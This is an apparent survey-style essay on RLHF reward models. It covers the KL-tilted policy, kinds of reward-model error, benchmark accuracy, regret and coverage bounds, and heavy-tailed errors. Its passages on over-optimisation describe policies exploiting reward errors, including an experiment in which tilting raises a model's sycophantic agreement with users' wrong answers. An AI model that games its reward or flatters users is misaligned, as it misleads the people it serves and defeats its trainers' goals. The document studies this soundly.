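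They take the reward model as given, and in their limitations section they call a reward model "always a proxy for the underlying task preferences". They mention inputs that fool reward models, bias from the choice of annotators, and disagreement among people that makes the idea of one true reward doubtful. So their argument supports the form of the tilted policy, a reference distribution reweighted by evidence, but not the specific policy that results from using a particular r̂.

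Another difficulty is that the literal version of the argument, in which exp(r) is the probability of a real event, sets β to 1. Setting β to 0.1 raises that probability to the tenth power, as if ten independent judges had each found the response inoffensive. In the example with the correct classifier, this cuts the blunt replies from 34% to 19%, although nine in ten judges would accept each of them. With this β, RLHF counts one network's score ten times, with the same mistakes each time. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that their view offers little guidance on choosing settings of this kind.

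The prior in the formula is a prior over responses, not over reward functions. The KL penalty therefore holds back each response according to how rare it was under the reference policy, whether its score rests on thousands of similar comparisons or the text is unlike anything people compared. Defenders of the penalty sometimes say that a good Bayesian should keep some prior rather than trust the reward model blindly. That is a good reason to have a penalty, but following the advice would mean estimating where the reward model is uncertain and updating less there, which leads to a policy other than π̂.

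### A perfect sampler at no cost

An example separates the three senses. Suppose a developer has a reference policy, a learned reward and a chosen β, and somebody offers her a free machine that instantly draws responses from exactly π̂ for any prompt. She is certain that it works. Would she connect it to her product without looking at any of its output?

The offer makes π̂ the endpoint as well as the maximiser. If π̂ were also the developer's goal, she would have no reason to wait before accepting. I expect nearly every developer would first draw some responses and ask people to read them. Since the machine is certain to deliver what it promises, this would test only her own choices of r̂, β and π_ref. If readers found the responses worse than those of the reference policy, she would turn the machine down, even though π̂ has the highest possible penalised score.

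The statistician can answer that the readers' judgements are new data, so the developer should add them to her comparisons, refit the reward and ask for a machine that samples from the new π̂. On this view, she always wants the tilted policy for her best current estimate of the reward. That seems a reasonable way to work, but it makes each π̂ provisional. She replaces it because she is comparing it with something else, and she would readily take a machine that samples from π* instead.

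Even that machine might not be exactly what she wants. If β was only a safety margin, she would now ask for a much smaller β. If she shares the worry about collapse, or relies on the reference policy for part of the task, she would keep a penalty. Deploying the result unchecked makes most sense when the reward closely matches what she wants, for instance when a computer checks a proof and only its correctness matters.

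Her check could also miss rare faults. With 300 responses, she has a 95% chance of seeing a fault that occurs once in 100 responses, but only a 3% chance of seeing one that occurs once in 10,000.

Best-of-Poisson sampling approximates the tilted policy. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) introduced it in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*. The method is best-of-n with n set to one plus a random draw from a Poisson distribution. They replace each score with its percentile rank among the reference policy's responses, which spreads the scores evenly between 0 and 1. With scores spread this way, the method's divergence from the reference is at most 0.007 nats larger than that of the tilted policy with the same mean score.

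Khalaf and colleagues had a method close to a perfect sampler, but they still tuned how strongly it selected on the learned reward. To choose the strength, they score a sample of responses with a trusted judge, which could be a stronger and more expensive reward model. In some of their experiments, the true reward rose and then fell as selection became stronger, so they chose the setting at the peak. If selecting on the learned reward lowers the true reward from the start, the best setting is no selection, and the developer keeps the reference policy.

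## How the learned reward differs from the true reward

Khalaf and colleagues had to tune the strength of selection because their learned reward was wrong about some responses. The error for a response y to a prompt x is the learned reward minus the true reward, r̂(x, y) − r*(x, y). Some errors shrink as developers collect more comparisons, others stay the same, and one kind does not affect the policy.

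| Difference | Where it comes from | Does more data of the same kind remove it? |
|---|---|---|
| A constant for each prompt | Comparisons reveal only gaps | No, but it has no effect |
| Wrong scale | Noise in people's choices sets the unit of reward | No, but changing β can correct a uniform error |
| Sampling error | Few comparisons of some responses | Yes, for responses that keep coming up |
| Limited capacity | The network can't represent or learn r* | No, though a better network may |
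| Wrong preference model | No single score per response explains the choices | No |
| Labellers and developers judge differently | Taste, haste or unclear instructions | No, only different labels would |
| Unfamiliar responses | The data contains nothing like them | Only if new comparisons include such responses |

### Level and scale

Since adding a constant for each prompt has no effect, developers can set the level of the reward as they like. Stiennon and colleagues shifted their reward model so that the human-written summaries in their dataset scored 0 on average. For the same reason, Liu and colleagues advise either fixing such a convention or using only the comparisons and rankings a reward model implies. A poem that scores 3 isn't necessarily better than a proof that scores 1 if they were written for different prompts.

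Scaling the learned reward changes the policy in the same way as changing β. A learned reward that is exactly twice r* ranks every pair correctly, but in the earlier example with responses A, B and C, it would raise the probability of B at β = 1 from 64% to 83%.

Errors of scale are hard to avoid because comparisons measure reward in units of labellers' inconsistency. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) describes the usual model of choice with a rationality parameter, written here as ρ:

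P(a preferred to b) = σ(ρ(r*(x, a) − r*(x, b))).

A larger ρ means more consistent labellers. The data determines only the product of ρ and the reward gap, and the standard fit sets ρ to 1. If careful labellers pick the better of two responses 90% of the time and hurried ones pick it 70% of the time, the fitted gaps for the same two responses are 2.20 and 0.85.

If the learned reward is off by the same factor on every prompt, a developer can correct for this by trying several values of β. Correcting a factor that varies between prompts is harder. If labellers are consistent about arithmetic and erratic about poetry, the fit stretches rewards on arithmetic prompts relative to poetry prompts, and no single β suits both. Setting a separate KL budget for each prompt would solve this. Rescaling also can't fix a reward that ranks all responses correctly but understates the gap between good and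 excellent ones.

### Too few comparisons

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2024), in *Iterative Data Smoothing*, studied sampling error on its own by replacing the neural network with a table that holds a separate reward for each of a few responses. They cite a standard result that, in this setting, the maximum-likelihood rewards converge to the true ones as the number of comparisons grows. The result assumes that the pairs come from a fixed distribution, that every response has some chance of being compared, and that people choose as the Bradley–Terry model describes.

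At any finite n, some of the fitted rewards can still be badly wrong. Zhu and colleagues give an example with three responses whose true rewards are 1, 0 and 0. The dataset compares response 1 with response 2 a thousand times, but with response 3 only once. The thousand comparisons give an estimate of the gap between responses 1 and 2 with a standard error of about 0.07. Response 3 wins its single comparison with probability 0.27. Whichever response wins, the fitted gap between responses 1 and 3 is infinite, as with the ten unanimous votes earlier, although the true gap is 1. If response 3 wins, it gets the highest fitted reward, although it is no better than response 2.

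This is consistent with the convergence result, which fixes how often each pair comes up and then lets the number of comparisons, n, grow. If responses 1 and 3 are compared once in every 1,000 comparisons, a dataset of 100,000 contains about 100 comparisons of that pair, and the standard error of the estimated reward gap is about 0.23. Zhu and colleagues instead fix n and choose a pair that comes up about once in n comparisons. They prove that for every n above 500 there is a three-response problem in which, with probability at least 0.09, the loss on new comparisons exceeds the best possible loss by an arbitrarily large amount. The 0.09 comes from multiplying the 37% chance that the rare pair comes up exactly once by the 27% chance that the lower-reward response is then preferred.

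The finite-n result is more relevant for language models because there are so many possible responses that a larger dataset always adds new ones that are compared only once. A test set drawn the same way as the training data would hardly reveal the problem, because only about one test pair in 1,000 in the example involves response 3.

Training a neural network on one response also changes its scores for similar responses, so a single vote seldom has such an extreme effect, but neural networks still overfit. When Zhu and colleagues trained reward models of 125 million to 3 billion parameters on labels from a 6-billion-parameter gold model, the loss on held-out comparisons began to rise after one or two passes through the data. Developers therefore often stop after one pass.

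The table model helps explain why stopping early works. After one gradient step from equal scores, each response's score has moved in proportion to its wins minus its losses. Suppose response 1 wins 731 of its 1,000 comparisons with response 2 and loses its only comparison with response 3. Its score rises by 461 units, response 2's falls by 462, and response 3's rises by 1. Response 1 is now correctly ranked first. Responses 2 and 3 are equally good, but their scores are far apart because response 3's has barely moved. This error is moderate, whereas the error without early stopping is enormous.

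### What the network can learn

Even with unlimited comparisons, a reward model would still be limited by its network. In 2020, Stiennon and colleagues trained seven reward models, from 160 million to 13 billion parameters, on 8,000 to 64,000 comparisons of summaries to measure the effects of model size and data. Doubling the data raised accuracy on held-out comparisons by about 1.1 percentage points, and doubling the model's size raised it by about 1.8 points. If the data trend continued, a gain of 5 points would take about 23 times as many comparisons.

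More recent results suggest that the choice of pretrained model can matter more than size. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) lists scores on RM-Bench, which includes hard pairs in which the wrong response has the more polished style. In the Skywork-Reward-V2 series, the models built on Qwen3 average 74.4% at 0.6 billion parameters and 82.6% at 8 billion, a gain of about 2.2 points per doubling in size. An 8-billion-parameter model built on Llama 3.1 averages 92.8%.

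The right data can help much more than Stiennon and colleagues' figure suggests. An older Skywork model, also built on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, averages 64.7% on RM-Bench and 49.3% on the hard pairs, where guessing would give 50%. It was trained on 80,000 pairs, according to *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026). A newer model of the same size, trained on 40 million pairs, averages 96.0% and gets 93.5% on the hard pairs. The datasets differ in more than size, so the gain isn't due to quantity alone, but the older model's errors clearly weren't caused by having too few parameters.

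More training data can also make a reward model worse at tasks it could already do. In *RM-OPD*, Su, Pan and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter reward model that writes a critique before giving its verdict. Training on mathematics raised its mathematics accuracy from 86.6% to 96.4% but lowered its safety accuracy from 71.9% to 68.9%. Adding code data then lowered both. Su and colleagues attribute these losses to conflicts between the updates for different subjects. When they trained a specialist for each subject and then taught one model of the same size to imitate all of them, that model came close to the specialists or beat them, so the network was large enough and the training method caused the losses.

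### One score for many people

The Bradley–Terry model assumes that a single set of scores explains everyone's choices. Suppose a third of people rank three responses in the order a, b, c, another third in the order b, c, a, and the rest in the order c, a, b. Two-thirds of people then prefer a to b, two-thirds prefer b to c, and two-thirds prefer c to a. No single set of scores can reproduce this cycle, even though each person's ranking is consistent.

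The rewards that maximum likelihood assigns to the responses in this cycle depend on which pairs the developers collected. If all three pairs are equally common, the three responses get the same reward, and the model predicts an even split on every pair. If the dataset contains only comparisons of a with b and of b with c, the reward of a is 1.39 higher than that of c. The model then predicts that 80% of people would choose a over c, when only a third would. More comparisons of the same pairs would make these estimates more precise but no more accurate.

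*Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) connects such cases to Arrow's impossibility theorem. The theorem shows that no rule for combining individual rankings can meet all of a short list of reasonable conditions, including that the combined ranking is transitive and that no one person dictates it. The paper concludes that nobody can merge people's preferences into one reward without making value choices. A rule that also used how strongly people feel could avoid this result, but a choice between two responses doesn't record strength of feeling.

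Even without cycles, pooled data doesn't show why labels disagree. Suppose 60% of labels favour a direct answer and 40% favour one with caveats. Each person might choose the direct answer 60% of the time, or 60% of people might always choose it and the other 40% never. With one label per pair and no record of who gave it, the two cases can't be distinguished, and the fitted reward gap is 0.41 in both. In the second case, that gap describes nobody's preferences. If the reference policy is evenly split, the tilted policy gives the direct answer 60% of the time at β = 1 and 98% at β = 0.1.

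*Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback* (2026) observes that most RLHF methods treat disagreement between annotators as noise. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) cites work that traces disagreement to ambiguous text and to differences in interpretation and values. It also cites a study of 1,500 participants from 75 countries that found preferences to be subjective and dependent on context. Fitting a single score to more anonymous votes won't separate groups of annotators with different preferences. To do that, developers need to know which labels came from the same person, or they need a model that infers the groups.

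### Responses unlike the training data

A reward model can generalize to unfamiliar material. Stiennon and colleagues trained theirs on summaries of Reddit posts and tested it on summaries of news articles. The 6.7-billion-parameter model agreed with labellers 66.5% of the time, almost as often as labellers agreed with one another (66.9%).

Their tests with edited summaries did expose a weakness in judging edits that shorten a summary. Labellers made small changes that improved a summary, and the reward model scored the improved version higher in 82.8% of cases. A separate group of people preferred it in 84.1%. When the improvement made the summary shorter, these figures fell to 62.6% for the reward model and 76.4% for the people. Longer summaries can cover more, so length was presumably a useful sign of quality in much of the training data. A reward model can't learn to distinguish length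 from quality using comparisons in which the two go together, however many there are.

The range of the data also matters because training produces responses that the reference policy seldom gives. Stiennon and colleagues dealt with this by collecting labels in rounds, and the data for their final reward model included more than 8,000 comparisons between summaries from policies they had trained against an earlier reward model. People also find such comparisons harder. Labellers agreed with researchers as little as 65% of the time when both summaries came from the same RL-trained policy, and as much as 85% of the time on the easiest pairs.

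### Which judgement counts as true

The size of each of these errors depends on what r* means. r* can describe the choices the average annotator makes, what the developers intend, or what people would choose after careful thought.

If r* describes labellers' choices, a reward model that predicts those choices perfectly has no error, even if the developers wanted something else. In Ziegler and colleagues' work on summarisation, labellers liked summaries that copied from the source. The resulting policies produced summaries that the labellers rated highly but the researchers thought were fairly poor. With more labels from the same people, the reward model would have matched their preferences more closely.

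Stiennon and colleagues' closer supervision of labellers reduced this mismatch. As noted earlier, labellers agreed with researchers 77% of the time, and researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time. The standard errors are 2 and 4 points, so the difference could easily be chance. On pairs with several labels, taking the majority of three raised agreement with researchers from 72% to 77%, so some of the disagreement was random error that extra labels could average out. If each label had been right 72% of the time, independently and on equally hard pairs, the majority would have been right 81% of the time, so some mistakes were probably shared or concentrated on difficult pairs.

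When the researchers discussed comparisons with each other, their agreement rose to about 95%. Some of the increase may come from people conforming, but its size suggests that quick choices often differ from considered judgements. A reward model fitted to quick choices could therefore predict them accurately but fail to match considered judgements on many pairs.

*DSArena* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found a similar conflict between presentation and correctness. Users submitted their own data, saw two complete analyses by different AI models, and voted for one without knowing which model wrote it. Three language models then judged 500 of the pairs. In 37 of these, the judges agreed that one report had the better figures and the other was more correct. Users chose the more correct report in 40.5% of those cases, while the three judges chose it in 68% to 78%.

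A reward fitted to the users' votes on those pairs would score the report with better figures about 0.38 higher. That difference is correct if r* describes the users' choices, but it has the wrong sign if r* describes accuracy. The evidence is limited. With 37 cases, the true rate at which users choose the more correct report could be anywhere from about 25% to 56%, and the judges decided which report was more correct. The users weren't necessarily mistaken, since Sun and colleagues point out that clear figures help people find the main results quickly. They suggest combining human votes with checks of correctness when training reward models.

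*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) questions more basic assumptions of the standard approach: that each person has a preference, that the labelling task captures it, and that combining the labels recovers the truth when people disagree. Somebody with no view about two responses will still pick one if the task requires it. These picks help to define r* if it describes choices, but if it describes considered judgement, there may be no true difference in reward for the reward model to learn.

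### How accurate reward models are now

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder successor to RewardBench, a widely used test of reward models. A reward model usually has to score the one correct response above three wrong ones, so guessing would get 25%. Models score about 20 points lower on average than on the original test, and one 70-billion-parameter model fell from 95.0% to 76.5%. If mistakes on the three wrong responses were independent, a score of 84% would correspond to about 94% accuracy when comparing the correct response with a single wrong one.

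The best model in Malik and colleagues' comparison, the Llama 3.1 version of Skywork-Reward-V2, averaged 84.1%. Weng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training*, reached 85.1% without human comparisons. In their method, one language model writes scoring criteria for each prompt, another judges responses against them and gives an overall mark, and code checks exact requirements such as length.

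| RewardBench 2 domain | Skywork reward model | Weng and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|
| Factual accuracy | 84.6% | 79.5% |
| Following precise instructions | 66.3% | 71.0% |
| Mathematics | 77.6% | 88.1% |
| Safety | 96.7% | 92.2% |
| Staying on topic | 98.4% | 82.7% |
| Several correct answers | 81.2% | 97.3% |
| Average | 84.1% | 85.1% |

The two rewards have almost equal averages but make errors in different places, so they would define quite different tilted policies. The last domain in the table is unusual because it tests the size of reward gaps as well as their direction. For example, when the request is to name a colour of the rainbow, part of the score depends on whether the reward gap between right and wrong answers is larger than the spread of rewards among the right ones.

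*Skill-RM* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports that a language model that consults scoring guides and runs checks before judging scored 85.0% on RewardBench 2, and 86.0% when it also had evidence specific to each question. The best model in *OSReward* (2026) was right 89.7% of the time when judging whether an AI agent had completed a job on a computer. The paper gives about 90% as a common working requirement for training.

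Accuracy is lower when measured against one person's preferences. The best result on *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) is 75.9%. In *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026), small reward models trained to predict people's ratings of personalised responses reached a rank correlation of only about 0.3 with those ratings. The judges in DSArena matched individual users' votes 66% to 67% of the time. Each pair had only one vote, so it is unclear how often a second user would have agreed with the first.

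None of these figures measures how accurate r̂ is on the responses that matter most for π̂. The responses in RewardBench 2 come from people and 20 existing models, but training moves a policy towards responses that its own reward model scores highly, including ones that reward model overrates.

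## How reward errors change the optimal policy

Training moves a policy towards responses that its reward model overrates, and the tilting formula shows how far. Dividing the formula for π̂ by the formula for π* cancels the reference policy and leaves

π̂(y|x) ∝ π*(y|x) exp((r̂(x, y) − r*(x, y)) / β).

So π̂ is the optimal policy for the true reward, with each response's probability multiplied by exp(error/β) and then renormalized. If the reward model overrates one response by 5β and scores the others correctly, the odds of that response are about 148 times what they would be under the true reward. Halving β squares this factor for the same error, so a developer who weakens the penalty to optimize the reward model's score more strongly also amplifies the effect of its errors.

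### A reward model that is usually right

In the earlier example with three responses, the reference policy produces A with probability 0.60, B with 0.39 and C with 0.01, and their true rewards are 0, 1 and −2. Suppose the reward model scores A and B correctly but gives C a score of 4. C might be a confident answer with invented sources, which labellers rarely saw.

This reward model does well on the usual test. Among pairs of different responses drawn from the reference policy, it correctly ranks the 96% that pair A with B and gets the other 4% wrong. It looks even closer to a perfect model when tested on people's choices. Under the Bradley–Terry model, people prefer B to A only 73% of the time, so even the true reward would agree with 73.8% of their choices, compared with 70.5% for the faulty one.

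The learned-reward tilt does much worse than those figures suggest.

| β | Probability of C under π̂ | Mean learned reward under π̂ | Mean true reward under π̂ | Mean true reward under π* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very large (reference) | 0.010 | 0.43 | 0.370 | 0.370 |
| 4 | 0.024 | 0.54 | 0.396 | 0.441 |
| 2 | 0.056 | 0.71 | 0.376 | 0.510 |
| 1 | 0.247 | 1.47 | −0.01 | 0.636 |
| 0.5 | 0.895 | 3.67 | −1.70 | 0.828 |

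As β falls, the learned reward keeps rising. The true reward rises slightly to a peak of about 0.397 near β = 3.5, then drops. At β = 1 the policy has a lower true reward than the reference policy, and at β = 0.5 nine responses in ten are C.

The mean true reward changes with 1/β at a rate equal to the covariance between r* and r̂ under the current π̂, so it peaks where that covariance reaches zero. Near the reference policy the covariance is positive (0.15), because most responses are A or B and the two rewards agree about those. As C becomes more common, the rewards disagree about more of the policy's responses, and the covariance falls below zero. A developer who measured the covariance only on samples from the reference policy would see no sign of the later fall.

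Underrating C by the same amount would do almost no harm. If the reward model gave C a −8 instead of a −2, then at β = 1 π̂ would virtually never produce C, which π* produces less than once in a thousand responses anyway. Overrating a rare response can make it most of what the policy produces, while underrating a response can at most remove it, which matters when the response is common and good.

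### The exact cost of an error

Let J*(π) be the penalised score of a policy under the true reward, that is, its mean true reward minus β times its divergence from the reference. By the identity behind the proof of optimality, every policy falls short of the best possible score by β times its divergence from π*. For π̂, this gives

J*(π*) − J*(π̂) = β KL(π̂ ‖ π*).

The left side is the regret, the penalised score that a developer loses by using the learned reward instead of the true one. In the example, the regret is about 0.07 at β = 4, 0.23 at β = 2, 1.20 at β = 1 and 4.24 at β = 0.5.

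Only part of the regret is lost true reward. At β = 1, π̂ has a mean true reward 0.65 lower than π*, and the other 0.55 of the regret is a larger KL penalty, because π̂ has moved further from the reference policy. True reward and penalized reward can also rank policies differently. At β = 4, π̂ has a higher true reward than the reference policy (0.396 against 0.370), but the penalty lowers its score to 0.337, while the reference policy has no penalty and stays at 0.370. The developer should prefer the reference policy if staying near it is part of what she wants, and π̂ if the penalty is only a safety margin.

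Dandapanthula and colleagues, who write β for what is 1/β here, rewrite the regret in terms of the errors themselves. They join the two rewards by a path, r_t = (1 − t) r̂ + t r*, which starts at the learned reward when t = 0 and ends at the true reward when t = 1. Each r_t has its own tilted policy. In the notation used here, the regret is

(1/β) ∫ (1 − t) Var_t(r̂ − r*) dt, with t running from 0 to 1,

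where Var_t is the variance of the error under the tilted policy for r_t. Since the weights 1 − t integrate to one half, the regret equals 1/(2β) times a weighted average of the error's variance along the path.

An error shared by all responses has no variance and causes no regret. When errors are small compared with β, the policies on the path are nearly identical, so halving every error cuts the regret to about a quarter. With larger errors, the variance depends heavily on the policy used to compute it. The error in the example has a variance of 0.36 under the reference policy and 6.7 under π̂ at β = 1.

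### Coverage

A developer can't compute the regret because she doesn't know π*. She may have some idea of how accurate the reward model is on responses like those in its training data, but she needs to know how well this accuracy carries over to responses from the policy she is about to train. That depends on coverage, meaning how well the training data represents those responses.

Write e for the error r̂ − r*, and suppose the data comes from the reference policy. The mean error under a policy π is Σ π(y|x) e(x, y). Multiplying and dividing each term by π_ref(y|x) turns this into an average, over the reference policy, of the ratio π/π_ref times the error. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average of a product is at most the product of the two root-mean-square values:

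|mean error under π| ≤ √(1 + χ²(π ‖ π_ref)) × (root-mean-square error under π_ref).

χ² is the chi-squared divergence, defined as the average of (π/π_ref)² under the reference policy, minus 1. The first factor is 1 when π and π_ref are the same and grows as π concentrates on responses that are rare in the data.

Tang, Chen and He (2026) apply this bound to RLHF in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*. A policy's KL penalty doesn't depend on the reward used to score it, so the bound also limits how far the learned reward can overstate the penalised score. They point out that the root-mean-square error is hard to observe, because pairwise labels don't reveal true rewards.

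In the example, the reward model is off by 6 on a response with probability 0.01, which makes the root-mean-square error 0.6. At β = 1 the coverage factor for π̂ is 2.62, so the mean error under π̂ can be at most 1.57. The actual mean error is 1.48, close to the bound because the only error is on the response whose probability has risen most. At β = 4 the bound is 0.61 and the actual mean error is only 0.14.

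Prompts can also differ from the training data. Tang and colleagues show that the overall factor is at most the factor for prompts times the factor for responses. For example, if coding questions make up 5% of the labelled prompts but 50% of the prompts in use, the factor for prompts is 2.3.

A small KL divergence doesn't guarantee a small coverage factor. Suppose a policy gives 1% probability to a set of responses that the reference policy produces once in a billion samples, and otherwise behaves like the reference. Its KL divergence is only 0.15 nats, because the logarithm turns a ratio of ten million into about 16, which is then weighted by the 1% probability. The coverage factor squares the ratio instead, and comes to 316. In *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025) prove a similar bound for errors in the reward gaps that comparisons reveal. They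 conclude that χ² is the better measure of whether a reward model's accuracy will transfer, and propose penalising it.

Dandapanthula and colleagues bound the regret as well. Converted to the notation used here, their result is

regret ≤ (1/(2β)) × (coverage factor) × (variance of the error on the data).

The coverage factor is a response's probability under a policy divided by its probability in the data, maximized over all responses and all policies on the path from π̂ to π*. In the example, with data from the reference policy and β = 1, the factor is 24.7, which is the ratio for response C under π̂. The bound on the regret is then 4.4, while the actual regret is 1.2.

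If the data came from π̂ instead, the coverage factor would fall to 1.33, but the variance of the error would rise to 6.7 and the bound would stay at about 4.4. Sampling from π̂ helps only when developers use the new labels to correct the reward. About a quarter of those samples would be C, so the mistake would be easy to notice.

### A few rare errors are enough

Dandapanthula and colleagues study how many labels it would take to find the errors in advance, using a simple model with one good output and K bad ones. The good output has a true reward of 0, and each bad output has a true reward of −1. The learned reward is correct for the good output but gives every bad output a positive score, γ. The reference policy produces a bad output with total probability ε, divided equally among the K.

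When ε = 0.01, γ = 1 and K = 100, the learned reward is too high by only 0.02 on average over samples from the reference policy. Tilting multiplies the odds of a bad output by exp(γ/β), so bad outputs become the majority once β falls below γ/log((1 − ε)/ε), which is 0.22 here. At β = 0.1, 99.6% of outputs are bad.

Suppose that labelling an output corrects only that output's score. If the developer has labelled 99 of the 100 bad outputs, the optimal policy at β = 0.1 still produces the remaining one in 69% of its responses, although the reference policy produces it once in 10,000 samples. Finding all 100 by sampling from the reference policy would take about 52,000 draws on average, while a sampler that drew only bad outputs, all equally often, would need about 520. Dandapanthula and colleagues prove more generally that sampling from the reference policy takes about 1/ε times as many labels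 as the best possible way of choosing outputs to label. They propose a sampling method that comes close to the best.

The assumption that each label corrects only one output makes the problem harder than it is for a neural network, which might learn from one invented source to score others lower. But the assumption also fits an experiment in which the researchers could compute the tilt exactly. They asked Qwen3.8-27B, a language model, trivia questions after a user had said they believed a wrong answer, and allowed it to give only the correct answer or the user's. The learned reward came from the same model, prompted to reward agreement with the user.

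The original policy was wrong 3.1% of the time. Tilting it by the learned reward with β = 0.25 raised this to 37.7%. Replacing the learned reward with the true one on 256 samples from the original policy still left the tilted policy wrong more than 33% of the time, because 97% of the samples were correct answers, on which the reward needed little correction. Labeling all 116 possible answers this way took more than 14,000 samples.

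### Heavy-tailed errors

The errors so far have been bounded. *Catastrophic Goodhart* studies unbounded errors and finds that the outcome depends on how quickly large errors become rare. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding x falls more slowly than any exponential as x grows, and light-tailed otherwise.

Suppose the chance that the learned reward exceeds x under the reference policy is 1/x³, for x of at least 1. This distribution is heavy-tailed, with a mean of 1.5. Scores above 1,000 come up once in a billion samples. A policy that raises their share to 1%, as in the coverage example, diverges from the reference by only 0.15 nats, yet its mean learned reward is about 16.5. A policy that produces scores above 100,000 once in 10,000 samples has the same mean reward and a divergence of 0.0024 nats.

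*Catastrophic Goodhart* proves this in general. If the learned reward is heavy-tailed under the reference policy, then for any mean reward and any limit on KL divergence, however small, some policy exceeds that mean while staying within that limit. If the true reward is light-tailed, a policy that close to the reference can't have a much higher true reward, so almost all of the apparent gain is error. By comparison, if the learned reward is light-tailed, with the chance of exceeding x falling as e^(−x), raising its mean by 15 takes a KL divergence of at least 12.2 nats.

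With a heavy-tailed learned reward, Z is infinite at every β, so π̂ doesn't exist and the penalised objective has no optimum. The policies in the theorem are therefore only one family among many with very high scores. The paper argues that actual training would more likely raise both the learned reward and the divergence without limit, and might also raise the true reward. With finitely many possible responses and finite scores, π̂ always exists and no distribution is strictly heavy-tailed. But a few extreme responses can still dominate if the scores follow a heavy-tailed pattern over a wide enough range.

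The researchers tested two open reward models for heavy tails. Scores from the larger, Starling 7B-alpha, looked roughly normal on 16,000 responses from Llama 7B-chat. Because sampling rarely finds extreme scores, the researchers also searched for token sequences that produce them. A policy that used the best sequence they found 1% of the time would gain less than 0.03 in reward, with a KL divergence of 13 nats. They therefore considered light-tailed errors more likely in these models, though they couldn't rule out higher scores that their search had missed. Capping the learned reward also prevents the problem, but a cap can introduce other errors where very large true rewards matter, as with the profits of a trading program.

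The paper has an encouraging theorem for light-tailed errors. If the true reward has no upper limit and the error is independent of it under the reference policy, the mean true reward under π̂ grows without limit as β approaches zero. Suppose both are normally distributed under the reference policy with mean 0, and the standard deviation is 1 for the true reward and 2 for the error. At β = 0.5, the mean learned reward under π̂ is 10, with 8 from error and 2 from true reward. Halving β doubles all three, so a stronger tilt always raises the mean true reward, even though four-fifths of the apparent gain is error.

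This result requires the error to be independent of the true reward. *Catastrophic Goodhart* gives an example where the error averages zero at every level of true reward, but large errors occur only when the true reward is between −1 and 1. Strong selection then favours responses in that range, so the mean true reward is no higher than 1. In the three-response example, a bounded error still ruins the policy because it falls on the worst response. *Catastrophic Goodhart* suggests that dependence between error and true reward explains why Gao and colleagues saw over-optimisation in their experiments, even though open reward models appear to be light-tailed.

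I think this makes dependence the more pressing concern for current reward models. A developer can cap scores or inspect their distribution, but she needs people to judge the highest-scoring responses to find out whether they are bad.

### Which policies the data has to cover

Theorists distinguish all-policy coverage, where the data represents the responses of every policy that training might produce, from single-policy coverage, where it represents those of only one policy, usually the best one. *Towards a Sharp Analysis of Offline Policy Learning for f-Divergence-Regularized Contextual Bandits* (Zhao, Ji and colleagues, 2025) measures both by the largest ratio of a response's probability under the policy to its probability under the reference.

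In the three-response example at β = 1, that ratio is 1.64 for π*, 24.7 for π̂, and 100 for a policy that always answers C. The data has good coverage of π*, so a method that needs only single-policy coverage would have enough information to do well. Plain tilting by r̂ goes wrong because it moves to a policy that the data covers badly.

Huang and colleagues use a similar example to show what can be achieved with single-policy coverage. A prompt has a safe response with a true reward of 0.5, an excellent one with a reward of 1, and two kinds of useless response with a reward of 0. With n comparisons, the reference policy gives the safe response with probability 1/2, the excellent response and one of the useless ones with probability 1/(2n) each, and the other useless response the rest of the time. The developer knows that one of the two rare responses is excellent, but not which.

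With n = 1,000, there is about a 14% chance that neither rare response appears in the data. The comparisons then give no evidence about which one is excellent, and the fitted reward may swap their rewards. No method can learn to give the excellent response in this case, but the data contains plenty of evidence about the safe one, so a good method should at least learn to give that. With the swapped reward, the tilted policy has a mean true reward of 0.47 at β = 0.15, close to the 0.5 of always giving the safe response. At β = 0.05, it gives the rare useless response 96% of the time, and its mean true reward is 0.02, below the reference policy's 0.25.

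Here a careful choice of β would have been enough, but the developer doesn't know that the rewards are swapped and can't tell where the safe range ends. Huang and colleagues also construct a harder case in which no value of β gives KL-penalised training a good result. They attribute this to how much tilting can multiply a response's probability. For rewards between 0 and 1, that factor can reach about 22,000 at β = 0.1. A penalty that includes χ² limits it to roughly 1 + 1/β, or 11 at the same β.

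When the data provides only single-policy coverage, the usual approach is pessimism, which lowers the scores of responses that the data leaves uncertain. Zhao, Ji and colleagues prove that pessimism works for KL-penalised problems, given enough data. They also prove that some dependence on coverage is unavoidable, because in the worst case any method needs an amount of data proportional to the largest ratio between π* and the reference policy.

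### How the penalty speeds up learning

The KL penalty also reduces the amount of data needed to reach low regret. *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF* (Zhao, Ye et al., 2024) proves that the number of comparisons needed to bring the regret below a small ε grows in proportion to 1/ε. Without the penalty, the standard rate is 1/ε². With the penalty, cutting the regret to a tenth would therefore take ten times as much data instead of a hundred times as much.

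With a penalty, the variance formula implies that regret grows with the square of small reward errors. The errors in a well-specified reward model shrink as 1/√n with n comparisons, so the regret shrinks at the faster rate of 1/n. Without a penalty, the best policy can jump from one response to another when their estimated rewards swap order, and the regret is then proportional to the error itself.

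The procedure has two rounds. In the first, people compare responses from the reference policy, and the developer fits a reward to these comparisons and uses it to tilt the reference policy. In the second, people compare responses from the tilted policy, and the developer refits the reward to all the data before the final tilt. Apart from logarithmic terms and a factor for the range of the rewards, the first round needs about D²/β² comparisons and the second about 1/(βε). D² measures coverage and affects only the first round, so poor coverage adds a fixed number of comparisons that doesn't grow as the developer aims for a smaller regret ε.

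That fixed term can be very large. D² compares how much two candidate reward functions can differ on any one response with how much they differ on average under the reference policy. If every response has a separate reward, D² is about 100 in the three-response example, and at least a million if some response has a probability of one in a million. D² is much smaller if the reward depends on a modest number of features that the data covers well, because the developer can then learn about rare responses from common ones. The developer doesn't know whether a neural reward model generalises in this way to the responses it overrates.

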